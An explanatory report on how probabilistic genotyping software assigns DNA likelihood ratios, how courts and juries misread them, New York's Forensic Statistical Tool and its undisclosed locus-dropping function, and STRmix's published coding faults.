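# Risks of AI tools that help judges and juries weigh forensic evidence

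## Likelihood ratios, DNA mixture software and the roles of judge and jury

Criminal courts often have to decide how much weight to give forensic evidence, such as a stain whose DNA resembles the defendant's or a bullet that resembles others from the same gun. Over the past two decades, laboratories have come to rely on software for part of that judgment. The most established tools are probabilistic genotyping programs, which model a mixed DNA sample statistically and report a number for how strongly it points to a named person. Newer tools, called case-analysis assistants, search, summarise or assess the material in a case, usually with a language model. Police, expert witnesses and judges have begun to use them.

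Either kind of tool can give a court a mistaken estimate of how strong the evidence is. People may defer to that estimate because a machine produced it, and the defence may have no practical way to test it. Understanding how this happens in actual cases requires knowing what a likelihood ratio is and roughly how a DNA program calculates one.

### Reading a mixed sample

*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2024), a scientific review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the biology behind these methods. Current forensic tests examine about 20 to 24 places on the genome, called loci, where a short DNA sequence repeats a number of times that differs between people. Analysts name the variants, called alleles, by their number of repeats. A person inherits one allele from each parent, so someone might be 12,13 at one locus and 9,9 at another. The laboratory copies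 the DNA many times, separates the copies by length and obtains a chart of peaks. A peak's position shows which allele it is, and its height shows roughly how much of that allele the copying produced.

When a sample has plenty of DNA from one person, the chart is easy to read because it shows one or two peaks at every locus. Extra peaks at several loci point to a second contributor (another person whose DNA is in the sample), and the analyst then has to work out which alleles came from the same person.

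The copying process makes this harder. It produces small false peaks, called stutter, typically one repeat shorter or longer than the true allele. A stutter peak can look exactly like a faint allele from someone who left very little DNA. When the sample holds only a few cells, as a swab from a door handle may, a contributor's allele can fail to show up on the chart, which analysts call drop-out. The chart can also show an allele that none of the contributors has, which is called drop-in. Two tests of the same weak sample can produce different charts.

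The chart doesn't show how many people contributed. Counting alleles gives a minimum, since a person normally has no more than two at a locus, so five real alleles require at least three people. But unrelated people share some alleles by chance, relatives share more, and drop-out hides others. The Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, a short explainer for judges, points out that a mixture from four people can look like a mixture from two or three. The analyst therefore supplies an assumed number. Some programs can work with a range of numbers, but someone still has to choose it.

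Assuming too many contributors to a DNA mixture can produce false support for including someone whose DNA is not in it, while assuming too few can produce false support for excluding someone whose DNA is. Experiments with samples from known people have shown both errors, according to the *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM, 2025), a group of practitioners from laboratories in the United States and Canada.

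### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio (LR) compares two competing accounts of the same findings, called propositions. In a DNA case the prosecution's proposition, Hp, might be that the defendant and one unknown person contributed to the sample. The alternative, Hd, might be that two unknown people did. The LR is the probability of the findings on the first account divided by their probability on the second:

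LR = P(findings | Hp) / P(findings | Hd)

The upright bar means "given that". The findings support Hp over Hd if the LR is above 1, Hd over Hp if it is below 1, and neither if it equals 1.

Kaye (2025) uses a coin to illustrate the likelihood ratio (LR) in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, the DNA chapter of the manual that US federal judges consult. Someone tosses either a fair coin or a trick coin with two heads, and it lands heads ten times in a row. The trick coin was certain to do that, while a fair coin had a 1 in 1,024 chance. The LR in favour of the trick coin is therefore about 1,000, however common or rare trick coins are.

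Kaye also describes a mixture simple enough to work through by hand. Two people contribute equal amounts of DNA, and at one locus the chart shows four peaks of equal height, for alleles A, B, C and D. The two genotypes (a person's pair of alleles) must be AB with CD, AC with BD, or AD with BC. Either person could have either genotype in each pairing, which makes six combinations.

To put numbers on it, suppose the defendant is AB, and write a, b, c and d for how common the four alleles are in the population. If he contributed, the other person must be CD, which has probability 2cd. If two unknown people contributed, any of the six combinations will do, and each has probability 4abcd. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2:

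LR = 2cd / 24abcd = 1 / 12ab = 1 / 0.24 ≈ 4.2

If A and B had appeared alone, in a sample from one person, the LR would have been 1 / 2ab, or 25. The second person's DNA therefore removes most of the evidence's strength at this locus. But the loci in a forensic kit vary more or less independently of one another, so their LRs multiply, and twenty loci with modest LRs of about 4 each give a combined LR of roughly a trillion.

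### What a probabilistic genotyping program does

The hand calculation assumes that every peak is an allele and that no allele is missing. Older laboratory practice was similar. An analyst set a height threshold and used it to classify each peak as an allele or not. Kaye objects that this treats a peak just above the threshold as certain and ignores one just below it, though the two are almost equally likely to be real.

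Probabilistic genotyping replaces the yes-or-no call with weights. Early programs, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool among them, considered only which alleles might be present and used estimated rates of drop-out and drop-in. The two programs that American laboratories now use most, STRmix and TrueAllele, also model the heights of the peaks. Gill and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, list the steps that STRmix repeats:

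1. Pick a locus at random and propose a set of genotypes for the contributors, for example AB for the first and CD for the second.
2. Change the other unknowns by a small random step. These include how much DNA each person left, how far it has degraded and how well each locus copied.
3. Calculate the peak heights that these values predict.
4. Score the proposal by how probable the real peaks would be if it were correct.
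5. Accept or reject it, under a rule that favours better scores but lets some worse ones through, and start again until the count of accepted proposals reaches a fixed number.

Statisticians call this procedure Markov chain Monte Carlo. It amounts to a random walk through the possible explanations of the chart, and the walk lingers where predicted and real peaks agree. The share of time it spends on a set of genotypes becomes that set's weight. The program then works out the probability of the findings under each proposition as a weighted sum:

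P(findings | H) = sum over all genotype sets of (weight of the set × probability of the set under H)

The weights are the same for both propositions because they depend only on the sample and the measuring process, but the second factor differs. Under Hp, one of the contributors has the defendant's genotype, so sets without that genotype add nothing to the sum. Under Hd, the probabilities come from how common the alleles are in the population. The LR is the sum under Hp divided by the sum under Hd.

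Suppose that in the four-peak example A and B are now tall and C and D short, so that one person clearly left much more DNA than the other. Four of the six combinations fit badly, and their weights fall towards zero. The two that remain pair AB with CD, in either order, and the LR for the AB defendant rises from 4.2 to 1 / 4ab, or 12.5. For a man of type AC, with c = 0.3, the LR falls from about 2.8 with equal peaks, which is mild support for his having contributed, to almost zero with unequal peaks. The old method considered only which alleles were present, so it could not have used the peak heights to distinguish the two men.

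Kaye compares a random walk to climbing in fog towards the highest summit in a region, where the climber may stop on a lower peak without knowing it. Two runs of the software on the same data will usually give slightly different results. The Federal Judicial Center warns that the software always returns a result, however poor the sample.

People make several of the decisions that shape that result. NIST lists the height threshold for peaks, the number of contributors, the choice of propositions, the population database and the program designers' modelling choices. It also reproduces worked examples by the forensic scientists Jo-Anne Bright and Michael Coble, who took the findings at just two loci and calculated the correct LR for each of four questions. The LR for the suspect was 4,143 when they assumed that the victim was one of the contributors and 2,895 when they did not. A standard 1%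 correction for shared ancestry reduced the second figure to 1,144. When the alternative was that the DNA came from the suspect's untested brother, the LR was 8.

NIST speaks of analysts "assigning" a likelihood ratio (LR) and holds that no single true LR exists for any sample. Two programs with different models can produce different LRs for the same sample. An LR reported without its propositions and assumptions is therefore close to useless to a court.

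### From an LR of 1,000 to a probability

Jurors want to know how probable it is that the defendant contributed, and the LR alone cannot tell them. Bayes' rule supplies the connection. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = LR × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds on Hp given everything in the case except the DNA evidence. The posterior odds also take the DNA evidence into account.

The same laboratory report can mean that the defendant probably contributed DNA or that he probably did not, depending on the other evidence. For example, an LR of 1,000 counts as "moderate support" on SWGDAM's scale of verbal labels. If nothing apart from the DNA separates the defendant from about 10,000 other people who could have left it, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. If other evidence has narrowed the field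 so that the prior odds are 1 to 100, the same multiplication gives odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

The best-known mistake with likelihood ratios is to ignore the prior odds, so that "the findings are 1,000 times more probable if he contributed" is misread as "he is 1,000 times more likely to have contributed". Statisticians call this the transposed conditional, and lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability of the findings given the proposition with the probability of the proposition given the findings. NIST gives the example that a cow almost certainly has four legs, but an animal with four legs is not almost certainly a cow.

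An LR of 1,000 produces odds of 1,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%, only if the prior odds were even, that is, if the jury already thought it as likely as not that the defendant contributed. Anyone who transposes the conditional implicitly makes that assumption.

Lawyers and judges regularly transpose the conditional probability. In *McDaniel v. Brown*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 2010, a DNA analyst answering the prosecutor's questions had inferred from a 1 in 3 million chance that a random person would match that there was only a tiny chance that the defendant was not the source. The Court called that reasoning faulty but left open whether the error had made the trial unfair. Kaye collects similar wording from judges writing about likelihood ratios, including the New Jersey appeals court in *State v. Pickett* and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, which in 2015 described a hair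 as 1,000 times more likely to have come from the defendant's dog than from any other dog.

Even critics of the software repeat the error. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns for access to the programs' source code, reports that prosecutors often describe a result as "X times more likely that defendant, rather than a random person, contributed". EFF does not mention that this wording is a transposed conditional.

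Defence lawyers also commit a fallacy when they argue that a DNA match proves nothing because other people would match by chance. If one unrelated person in a million would match, three or four people in a city of 3.6 million should match by chance. Yet even if every inhabitant were an equally good suspect beforehand, the match raises the defendant's probability from 1 in 3.6 million to better than 1 in 5. Kaye also objects that the starting assumption is unrealistic, since a case with any other evidence does not have 3.6 million equal suspects. He notes an earlier scientific committee's finding that jurors who hear both fallacies tend to be swayed by the defendant's.

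### Testing the numbers

If no true LR exists, in what sense can a program be wrong? No single LR can be checked against a correct value, but a large collection of LRs can still provide evidence about a program's accuracy. EFF overlooks this when it argues that nobody can establish which program is the most accurate because testers in a controlled test know whether a person's DNA went into the mixture, but not whether the right LR was a hundred or a million.

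The relevant property is calibration: stated strengths should match reality, so that large LRs for a false proposition turn up as rarely as their size implies. Probability theory puts a limit on how often they may turn up. Take all the possible findings that would produce an LR of x or more. For each of them, by the definition of the LR, P(findings | Hd) is no greater than P(findings | Hp) divided by x. Now add these probabilities together. On the Hd side the total is the chance that a non-contributor receives an LR of x or more. On the Hp side the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Hence:

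P(LR ≥ x | Hd) ≤ 1 / x

At most one non-contributor in 1,000 should get an LR of 1,000 or higher, and at most one in a million should get an LR of a million or higher. SWGDAM calls this Turing's rule. The derivation assumes that the program's probabilities are correct, so the rule can be used to test them. If far more than one non-contributor in 1,000 gets an LR above 1,000, something in the model, the settings or the code is wrong.

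Laboratories can run the test by simulating thousands of genetic profiles, drawing alleles in proportion to how common they are, and comparing each profile with a mixture to which none of these false suspects contributed. SWGDAM gives figures for one mixture in which the first person had left five times as much DNA as the second. The highest LR was 0.002 among 100 false suspects, 85 among 10,000 and 270,000 among a million. These results are consistent with the rule, but they mean that a laboratory which has tried only a few hundred false suspects has learned almost nothing about its LRs in the millions. Testing an LR of a trillion directly would take trillions of profiles, so statisticians have devised sampling shortcuts for figures of that size.

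The rule also guards only against overstatement. A program that gave an LR of 1 for every comparison would satisfy it but be useless. Testers therefore also check that real contributors receive large LRs, and that those LRs shrink as the sample gets poorer. They must match the test to the alternative proposition, because a limit that holds for unrelated strangers does not protect the contributor's brother.

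Consistency is a much weaker check than accuracy, and courts have confused the two. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a federal court in Minnesota treated the small variation between STRmix runs, no more than a factor of ten, as evidence that a larger LR really did mean much stronger evidence. Kaye responds with the example of scales that always show a one-gram weight as 1 to 10 grams and a one-kilogram weight as 100 to 1,000 kilograms. The readings for each weight stay within a factor of ten, but those for the one-kilogram weight are at least 100 times too high.

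Software engineers distinguish verification from validation, and the cases depend on the difference. Verification means checking whether the program correctly implements its specification, while validation means checking whether the method gives sound results for the kind of sample in hand. A program can pass one check and fail the other. For example, the code may correctly implement a model that can't handle a mixture of DNA from five people, or it may implement a good model but contain an error that appears only with unusual inputs. Validation relies mainly on trials with known-source samples, which laboratories make from the DNA of known people. These trials reveal a programming error only if one of the samples triggers it.

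Mixture software is also validated only for certain kinds of samples. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology judged STRmix and TrueAllele reliable for mixtures of three people, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA and the sample was large enough. Kaye reports that later studies covered mixtures of up to ten people. In 2024 NIST found that the publicly accessible data still lacked the detail an outsider would need to assess the methods' reliability, and it would not apply a general verdict to any particular case. In its view, the assessor needs results from known samples about as complex as the one in dispute.

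### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

In American courts, the judge first decides whether the jury may hear expert evidence, a role lawyers call gatekeeping. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), which some states still follow, the judge considers whether the method is generally accepted in its field. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge examines reliability directly, considering testing, error rates, standards, peer review and general acceptance. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Rule 702 covers witnesses, so output that reaches the court without an expert falls outside it. The proposed Rule 707 is meant to close that gap.

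Courts have almost always admitted the results of probabilistic genotyping over objections to their scientific basis, according to Kaye, although appeal courts have sent some cases back for a fuller hearing. The Federal Judicial Center's explainer states that courts have generally ruled such data inadmissible. The cases Kaye assembles are a better guide, because the only decision the explainer cites is *United States v. Carney* (2022), which Kaye lists among rulings that accepted mixture analysis done by hand.

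*United States v. Williams* (2019) is an exception that shows how gatekeeping can be effective. A federal court in California excluded an LR from a program called Bullet. The developers had validated it for mixtures of up to four people, and nobody could show that the sample had not come from five. The judge could recognise this problem without mastering the mathematics.

Judges may also exclude evidence whose risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. No federal court has used that power against a DNA match probability merely because jurors might mistake it for the probability that the defendant is not the source. Courts have preferred careful wording, cross-examination and instructions. This leaves the jury to weigh the number. The laboratory cannot do this for them because, under Bayes' rule, the probability that the defendant contributed also depends on the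 prior odds, which come from the alibi, the witnesses and the rest of the trial. An expert who states that probability takes over part of the jury's work, usually without knowing the other evidence.

Jurors also have to keep in mind that the LR addresses whose DNA is in the sample, not how or when it got there. NIST gives the example of a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch, which can yield very similar LRs but differ enormously in what they reveal about the crime. The usual calculation also leaves out the possibility of a laboratory blunder, such as switching two tubes. This omission matters more as LRs grow. If blunders cause a laboratory to report a false match once in 10,000 comparisons, a reported match can never support an LR above about 10,000, whatever figure the software printed, because a match would be reported at least that often when the person's DNA was not in the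 sample. Kaye notes that courts have nonetheless been unreceptive to proposals for combining the risks of a coincidental match and a laboratory error into one number.

### Programs that calculate and models that write

People often call all of this "AI", and the boundary is not perfectly sharp. The Federal Judicial Center describes the random-walk procedure as a type of machine learning, and STRmix's developers have published work on combining their program with a neural network so that analysts no longer have to sort real peaks from false ones. Still, the core of a probabilistic genotyping program is a statistical model that somebody wrote down, with named propositions and explicit assumptions. An expert with access to the program can change the number of contributors, run it again and see the effect on the LR.

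Unlike DNA mixture software, a language model generates text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a vast body of writing. Unless it passes the data to a separate program, it uses no model of how DNA produces peaks and computes no probability under either proposition. It can still write that the DNA offers "very strong support", the same words a laboratory report uses. In a DNA program's output, that label means an LR of at least a million, but a language model can produce the phrase without any ratio having been calculated.

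DNA programs and language models also need different tests. An error in a DNA program produces a wrong number, which testers can sometimes detect using known-source samples and the 1 / x limit. A language model may omit the laboratory's caveat about a fifth contributor from its summary, or add a conclusion that the report never drew. No calibration limit applies to wording, so testers have to compare the summary with the documents behind it. A summary can also misstate what a correct LR means. If it changes "the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if he contributed" to "he is 1,000 times more likely to have contributed", the number stays the same, but a reader may think the probability that the defendant contributed is 99.9% when it is 9%.

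## New York's Forensic Statistical Tool and its undisclosed step

For more than five years, the DNA laboratory of New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner calculated likelihood ratios (LRs) by a method that differed from the one it had published. The laboratory built its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), when nobody was selling such software. Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, names two of the laboratory's scientists, Theresa Caragine and Adele Mitchell, as the inventors. Outside consultants wrote the code.

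The New York State Commission on Forensic Science, which approves laboratory methods, accepted FST in December 2010. The laboratory began using it in casework in April 2011, withdrew it the same month for fixes and brought it back in July, according to the timeline in *Decoding Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (Matthews, Goldthwaite and Adams, 2020). No independent expert reviewed the program until September 2016. The laboratory estimated that it used FST in about 1,350 cases, including some for police forces as far away as Montana and Texas. In January 2017 it switched new cases to STRmix, which also had coding faults.

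The commission based its approval on a validation study that the laboratory designed and ran. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, describes 439 mixtures of DNA from two or three known people. The laboratory compared each mixture with its contributors and with 1,246 non-contributors.

FST calculates an LR for each of 15 loci, using preset rates of drop-out and drop-in, and multiplies the results. It does this four times, using allele frequencies for Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic populations, and the laboratory reported the lowest of the four results. Its reports also described the support as "limited" for an LR of 1 to 10, "moderate" for 10 to 100, "strong" for 100 to 1,000 and "very strong" above 1,000. SWGDAM's scale requires an LR of a million for "very strong" support.

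Years after the April 2011 withdrawal, Craig O'Connor, a geneticist at the laboratory, testified that the reason was that FST had produced a negative LR, which is mathematically impossible (Geiger, 2022, *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat*). O'Connor blamed unrelated maintenance on the software. The laboratory rewrote part of the code, ran what it called a performance check and went back to casework. Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, acknowledged in a 2017 affidavit that it had neither repeated the validation study nor told the commission about the change, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

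### What Nathan Adams found in the code

In 2015 police found two guns in a Bronx apartment and arrested Kevin Johnson, who sometimes stayed there. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for his DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other. His lawyers asked for the source code, and in mid-2016 Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the laboratory to hand it over. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a private forensics firm, reviewed the code for the defence.

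He found a function named CheckFrequencyForRemoval that could delete whole loci before FST calculated anything. The laboratory had described its method in sworn testimony and in journal articles, and neither account included such a step. For each locus, the function does the following:

1. List every allele that appears in any of the repeated tests of the sample.
2. Add up how common those alleles are in one of the four populations.
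3. If the sum is 0.97 or more, mark the locus for removal. If it is less, try the next population.
4. Once every locus has had its turn, delete the marked ones from the sample and from the profiles of the people compared with it.

Suppose a locus shows four alleles with frequencies of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.13 among Hispanic people. These add up to 0.98, so FST drops the locus from all four calculations, even if the same alleles add up to only 0.90 in each of the other populations. Reporting the lowest of the four LRs therefore does not protect a defendant against the deletion. Buckleton and Curran (2020) state the same rule in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*. John Buckleton is one of STRmix's developers, not a defence expert.

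Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues regard the function as a workaround that avoided faulty arithmetic without fixing it. The true frequencies of different alleles at a locus can't add up to more than 1, but FST's sums sometimes did. The program gave very rare alleles a minimum frequency, which inflates the total, and repeated tests of a weak sample can add drop-in alleles to the list. If a program calculates the frequency of all the unseen alleles by subtracting such a sum from 1, it gets a negative number, which may have caused the impossible LR.

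FST gave the analyst no sign that it had removed anything. Adams wrote in his affidavit that "the correctness of the behavior of the FST software should be seriously questioned", and he doubted that an experienced software team had built it.

### How a missing locus changes the total

Removing a locus divides the total by that locus's LR. The total rises if the locus favoured the defendant and falls if it favoured the prosecution. Take a sample with five usable loci:

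| Loci used | Calculation | LR | Laboratory's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 × 0.1 | 36 | Moderate |
| Without the locus at 0.1 | 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 | 360 | Strong |
| Without the locus at 5 | 4 × 6 × 3 × 0.1 | 7.2 | Limited |

A locus can have a likelihood ratio as low as 0.1 when the defendant carries an allele that is missing from the chart. The prosecution's proposition can then be true only if that allele dropped out.

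The function picks out loci where the chart shows nearly every allele that people in some population carry. If the alleles shown make up 97% of the total, about 94% of unrelated people (0.97 × 0.97) have both of their alleles among them, whether or not they touched the item. For many of these people, the locus provides very little information. The other 6% have at least one allele that is missing from the chart. When FST dropped the locus, it discarded useful evidence for any innocent defendant in that group.

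### The Clarkson measurements

The code became public in October 2017, which allowed Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, a team led from Clarkson University, to measure the function's effect. They ran the laboratory's 439 validation mixtures through two copies of FST, one with the function working and one with it disabled. The disabled copy stood in for the original code from before the change, which the laboratory had not released. The function removed at least one locus from 104 mixtures, or 23.7%.

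They first compared the mixtures with their true contributors, making 1,245 comparisons. The verbal label changed in 36 of them, or 2.9%. That percentage understates the effect on the affected samples, because most of the comparisons involved mixtures that the function did not affect. The 104 affected mixtures had two or three contributors each, so they accounted for roughly 210 to 310 comparisons, and the label changed in about 12% to 17% of those.

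The team then took 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed, for 28,000 comparisons. The published tables show which way the labels moved:

| People compared | Comparisons | Labels that changed | Towards inclusion | Towards exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real contributors | 1,245 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| Non-contributors | 28,000 | 116 | 43 | 73 |

(The study's text gives 115 changes for the non-contributors, but its table adds up to 116.)

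In both groups, the function moved more labels towards exclusion than towards inclusion. Most changes were to a neighbouring label, but a few were large. One real contributor's LR fell from above 1,000 to between 10 and 100. Two non-contributors' LRs fell, correctly, from slight support for inclusion to below 1 in 1,000. Four non-contributors' LRs changed from supporting exclusion to wrongly supporting inclusion, while five changed from wrongly supporting inclusion to supporting exclusion.

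Matthews and colleagues point out that 0.08% of the non-contributors received an LR above 1, against 0.03% in the laboratory's validation study. The function does not explain that difference, because the count was 23 both with the function working and with it disabled. A more likely cause is that the 40 mixtures were a harder set. Only one non-contributor got an LR above 1,000, and did so in both versions, while the 1 / x limit would allow 28.

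These results are less alarming than the discovery itself, and the people who reported them had no motive to play the problem down. The study's co-authors included Adams and two lawyers from the Legal Aid Society, New York City's main public defender, which had fought FST in court for years. They found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage the defence. Still, the laboratory had made many of its validation samples from clean blood and cheek swabs, and the study can't show how often the function mattered in degraded samples from real crime scenes.

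A separate article, *Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool*, ran simulations of three-person DNA mixtures on a near clone of FST. On average, dropping a locus with six peaks favoured the defendant, but dropping one with five peaks favoured the prosecution. A defendant could not have relied on the function to help him, and because the FST report did not mention removals, he had no way of finding out whether a locus had been dropped.

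### Why validation had not exposed the step

The simplest reason is that the laboratory finished its validation study before the function existed. The commission therefore approved a program that used all 15 loci, but the courts received results from a later version that sometimes used fewer.

After the change, the laboratory relied on the performance check. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the check covered twelve samples. The function removed one locus from each of two samples and nothing from the other ten. In 2013 the laboratory added four samples, none of which triggered the function. The check could confirm that FST no longer printed impossible numbers, but it was too small to measure the effect of a step that altered nearly a quarter of the validation mixtures.

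A full second validation might not have caught the function. The two versions seem to separate real contributors from other people about equally well, since each produced 23 false inclusions, and there is no true LR that a tester could use to show that 360 is wrong and 36 is right. A tester could have noticed the function from outside only by running the same crowded mixtures through the old and new versions and asking why the numbers differed.

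Verification, which compares a program's code with its published method, is the right check for this kind of fault. The published method used every locus, so a programmer who made the comparison would have found the discrepancy at once. But a scientist who had worked on the laboratory's techniques told ProPublica anonymously that few people, if any, at the laboratory or on the state's expert panel had the skill to check the software.

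### The laboratory's rebuttal

The laboratory gave two answers, the first of which is hard to accept. Lien said in an affidavit that the 2011 modification "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not have to go to the commission. But the choice of which loci to include in the calculation is ordinarily understood as part of the method, and the laboratory stated in its own published account that all of them were included.

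The laboratory also maintained that FST's results remained reliable. It dismissed Adams's criticisms as stylistic, and its general counsel, Florence Hutner, told Judge Caproni in October 2017 that it would continue to defend the program. The DNA Subcommittee, the panel of scientists that advises the state commission, supported the laboratory. In December 2017, after reviewing the laboratory's response to its critics and more than 1,700 pages of documents, the panel's chair wrote that the performance checks had been adequate and that FST had not needed a new validation.

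The Clarkson figures give the laboratory some support on reliability, at least for samples like those in the validation study, but they don't make its performance checks adequate. When the laboratory resumed casework in July 2011, it had seen the function act on two loci in two samples. It had not measured the effect, so it did not know that the effect was usually small.

A function that tends to favour defendants overall can also disadvantage some of them. The LR of 156 in Johnson's case was close to the boundary between "moderate" and "strong". If the function had removed one locus with an LR of 0.5, the figure would have been 78 without the function.

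### The courts

Defence lawyers asked for the source code for years, but the laboratory refused, saying it was proprietary. The Legal Aid Society obtained the validation data through litigation and used them in a long hearing before Judge Mark Dwyer in Brooklyn between 2012 and 2014. Its experts had to criticise FST's design without seeing the code. Bruce Budowle, an architect of the FBI's national DNA database, objected that FST assumed the same rates of missing and stray alleles for every mixture of a given size. Ranajit Chakraborty, who as a member of the DNA Subcommittee had voted to approve FST, testified that he would now vote against it.

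Dwyer excluded the FST results in November 2014, but almost every other judge admitted them. Caproni's order in the Johnson case could have led to a ruling on the program with its code in evidence, but prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before the hearing. Johnson pleaded guilty anyway, in May 2017, and received 28 months in prison. That October, Caproni lifted the order that had kept the code secret. ProPublica had requested this, and the laboratory did not oppose it.

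New York's highest court considered the issue in 2020. Cadman Williams had shot a man in the Bronx, and the laboratory had analyzed DNA from the gun with FST and with low copy number testing, a technique for tiny samples that adds three rounds of copying to the usual 28. FST first gave an LR of 4.13 million for his DNA on the handle, and 125 million after further testing. The trial judge admitted these figures without holding a *Frye* hearing on either method.

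In *People v Williams*, Fahey (2020) wrote for a majority of four judges that it was an error to refuse a hearing. The laboratory was the only developer and the only user of FST, which he called "an invitation to bias". He wrote that the panel's approval was some evidence of acceptance but could not replace scrutiny by scientists with no professional interest in the program.

Despite that language, the majority did not hold FST unreliable or inadmissible. It judged the ruling under review by the scientific record of the time, before Adams had read the code, so the undisclosed function played no part in the decision. The decision did not help Williams, because the court found the rest of the evidence, including video of the shooting and an eyewitness, overwhelming.

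Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the trial judge should have held a hearing but objected to the majority's tone. She thought the majority had undervalued the state's oversight of the laboratory. Her own concern was that the swab from the gun's trigger had yielded 17.2 picograms of DNA, about three cells' worth, while the laboratory's validation for such mixtures appeared to go no lower than 25 picograms. She also noted that FST's first report in the case dated from July 2011, the month the program came back into use.

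New Jersey's appeals court went further in the Rochat case. Barbara Vernieri, an estate agent, died in 2012 after someone beat her and set her on fire. Investigators swabbed the kitchen sink of a condominium that Daniel Rochat could enter, and sent the swabs to New York. FST's main result concerned the victim. It gave an LR of 71.2 million favouring Vernieri and an unknown person as the contributors to one sample over two unknown people. When the laboratory compared Rochat with an unknown person as the second contributor, the result favoured the unknown person by a factor of 575.

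The analyst told the jury that the mixture was 71.2 million times "more likely to have come from" Vernieri and another person. This wording is an error known as the transposed conditional. The jury convicted Rochat in June 2017, four months before the code became public.

In January 2022 the appeals court reversed the conviction. It held that the state had not clearly established that either FST or low copy number testing was generally accepted. Geiger reasoned that the laboratory could not show acceptance by pointing to its own validation, and that a single expert panel did not amount to the scientific community. He found the remaining evidence, including disputed phone records and a shoe print, too weak to make the error harmless.

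*Geiger* also relied on an earlier New Jersey opinion, *State v. Pickett*, which said that FST was "overestimating the likelihood of guilt" because of the removed loci. The Clarkson measurements do not support that as a general claim. The *Geiger* ruling does not depend on it, though, because a method can lack general acceptance whether its errors favor the prosecution or the defense.

### What happened to past convictions

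In September 2017 the Legal Aid Society and the Federal Defenders of New York asked the state inspector general to investigate the laboratory's use of both techniques. A month later she had not said whether she would do so. The known results come from individual appeals and vary with the strength of the other evidence.

Williams's conviction stands. In *People v. Pelt*, a weapon case from Queens, an appeals court followed the *Williams* decision and ordered a new trial. According to New York Appellate Digest (2020), the court reasoned that the trial judge should have either excluded the FST evidence or held a hearing on it. Rochat won his appeal, but a second jury convicted him in April 2024, and Newsday reports that the judge again sentenced him to life in prison.

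Most people whose cases involved FST never had a ruling of this kind. Defence lawyers told ProPublica that most defendants with unfavourable results pleaded guilty, and a senior Queens prosecutor, Eric Rosenbaum, called the program "devastating in court". A guilty plea makes a case much harder to reopen. The code is now public, so an expert with the original DNA data can rerun an old case with the function switched off and see whether the LR changes. However, a defendant cannot tell from the laboratory's reports that this would be worth doing.

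## Coding faults in STRmix and unprotected DNA data files

STRmix, the program that replaced FST in New York, has also had programming errors, or miscodes, but its developers publish them. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* lists fifteen that could change a reported LR. Scientists at government laboratories in New Zealand and South Australia wrote the program. According to STRmix's *Software Has Proven Highly Effective in Resolving Complex Mixed DNA Profiles*, it has produced results in more than 700,000 criminal cases, so a fault that affects one case in a thousand would affect more than 700.

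### The disclosed faults

The table follows the order of the developers' list. A dash means that the list gives no size for the effect.

| Versions | What the program did wrong | Effect on the LR |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1.08 | Counted some of the suspect's alleles twice when correcting for shared ancestry | Very small |
| Before 2.0.6 | The Queensland fault, described below | Usually within a factor of ten |
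| 2.3 to 2.3.09 and 2.4 to 2.4.04 | Misjudged the expected heights of missing peaks when several alleles had dropped out at one locus | Very small, in the suspect's favour |
| 1.0 to 2.4.05 | Mishandled drop-in, and later one kind of stutter, in database searches and in calculating the margin of uncertainty | None detected in trials |
| Before 2.4.08 | Gave results that depended on the order of the contributors when several had dropped alleles at one locus | Usually under a factor of ten |
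| Before 2.4.08 | Mishandled drop-in early in the random walk | Usually under a factor of ten |
| Before 2.4.08 | Sometimes used the wrong allele frequency in searches for relatives | Mostly within a factor of ten |
| Before 2.3.07 | Reused one random starting number for every run begun between midnight and 1 a.m. | – |
| 2.0 to 2.6 | Penalised a stray peak twice if the input file listed it twice | – |
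| 2.6.0 and 2.6.1 | Failed to rescale some genotype weights | – |
| 2.6.0 to 2.6.2 | Let settings change with the timing of parallel tasks | – |
| 2.3.07 | Sorted contributors by amount of DNA without also sorting their degradation values | Little for real contributors |
| 2.0 and 2.4 to 2.7.0 | Exceeded the largest number it could store in very long runs | Usually too low |
| 2.6.0 to 2.6.3, 2.7.0 and 2.8.0 | Miscounted steps when working with a range of contributor numbers | Less than the normal variation between runs |
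| 2.10 | Gave different results depending on whether the analyst calculated the LR in the same run or later, when using a companion program's peak probabilities | – |

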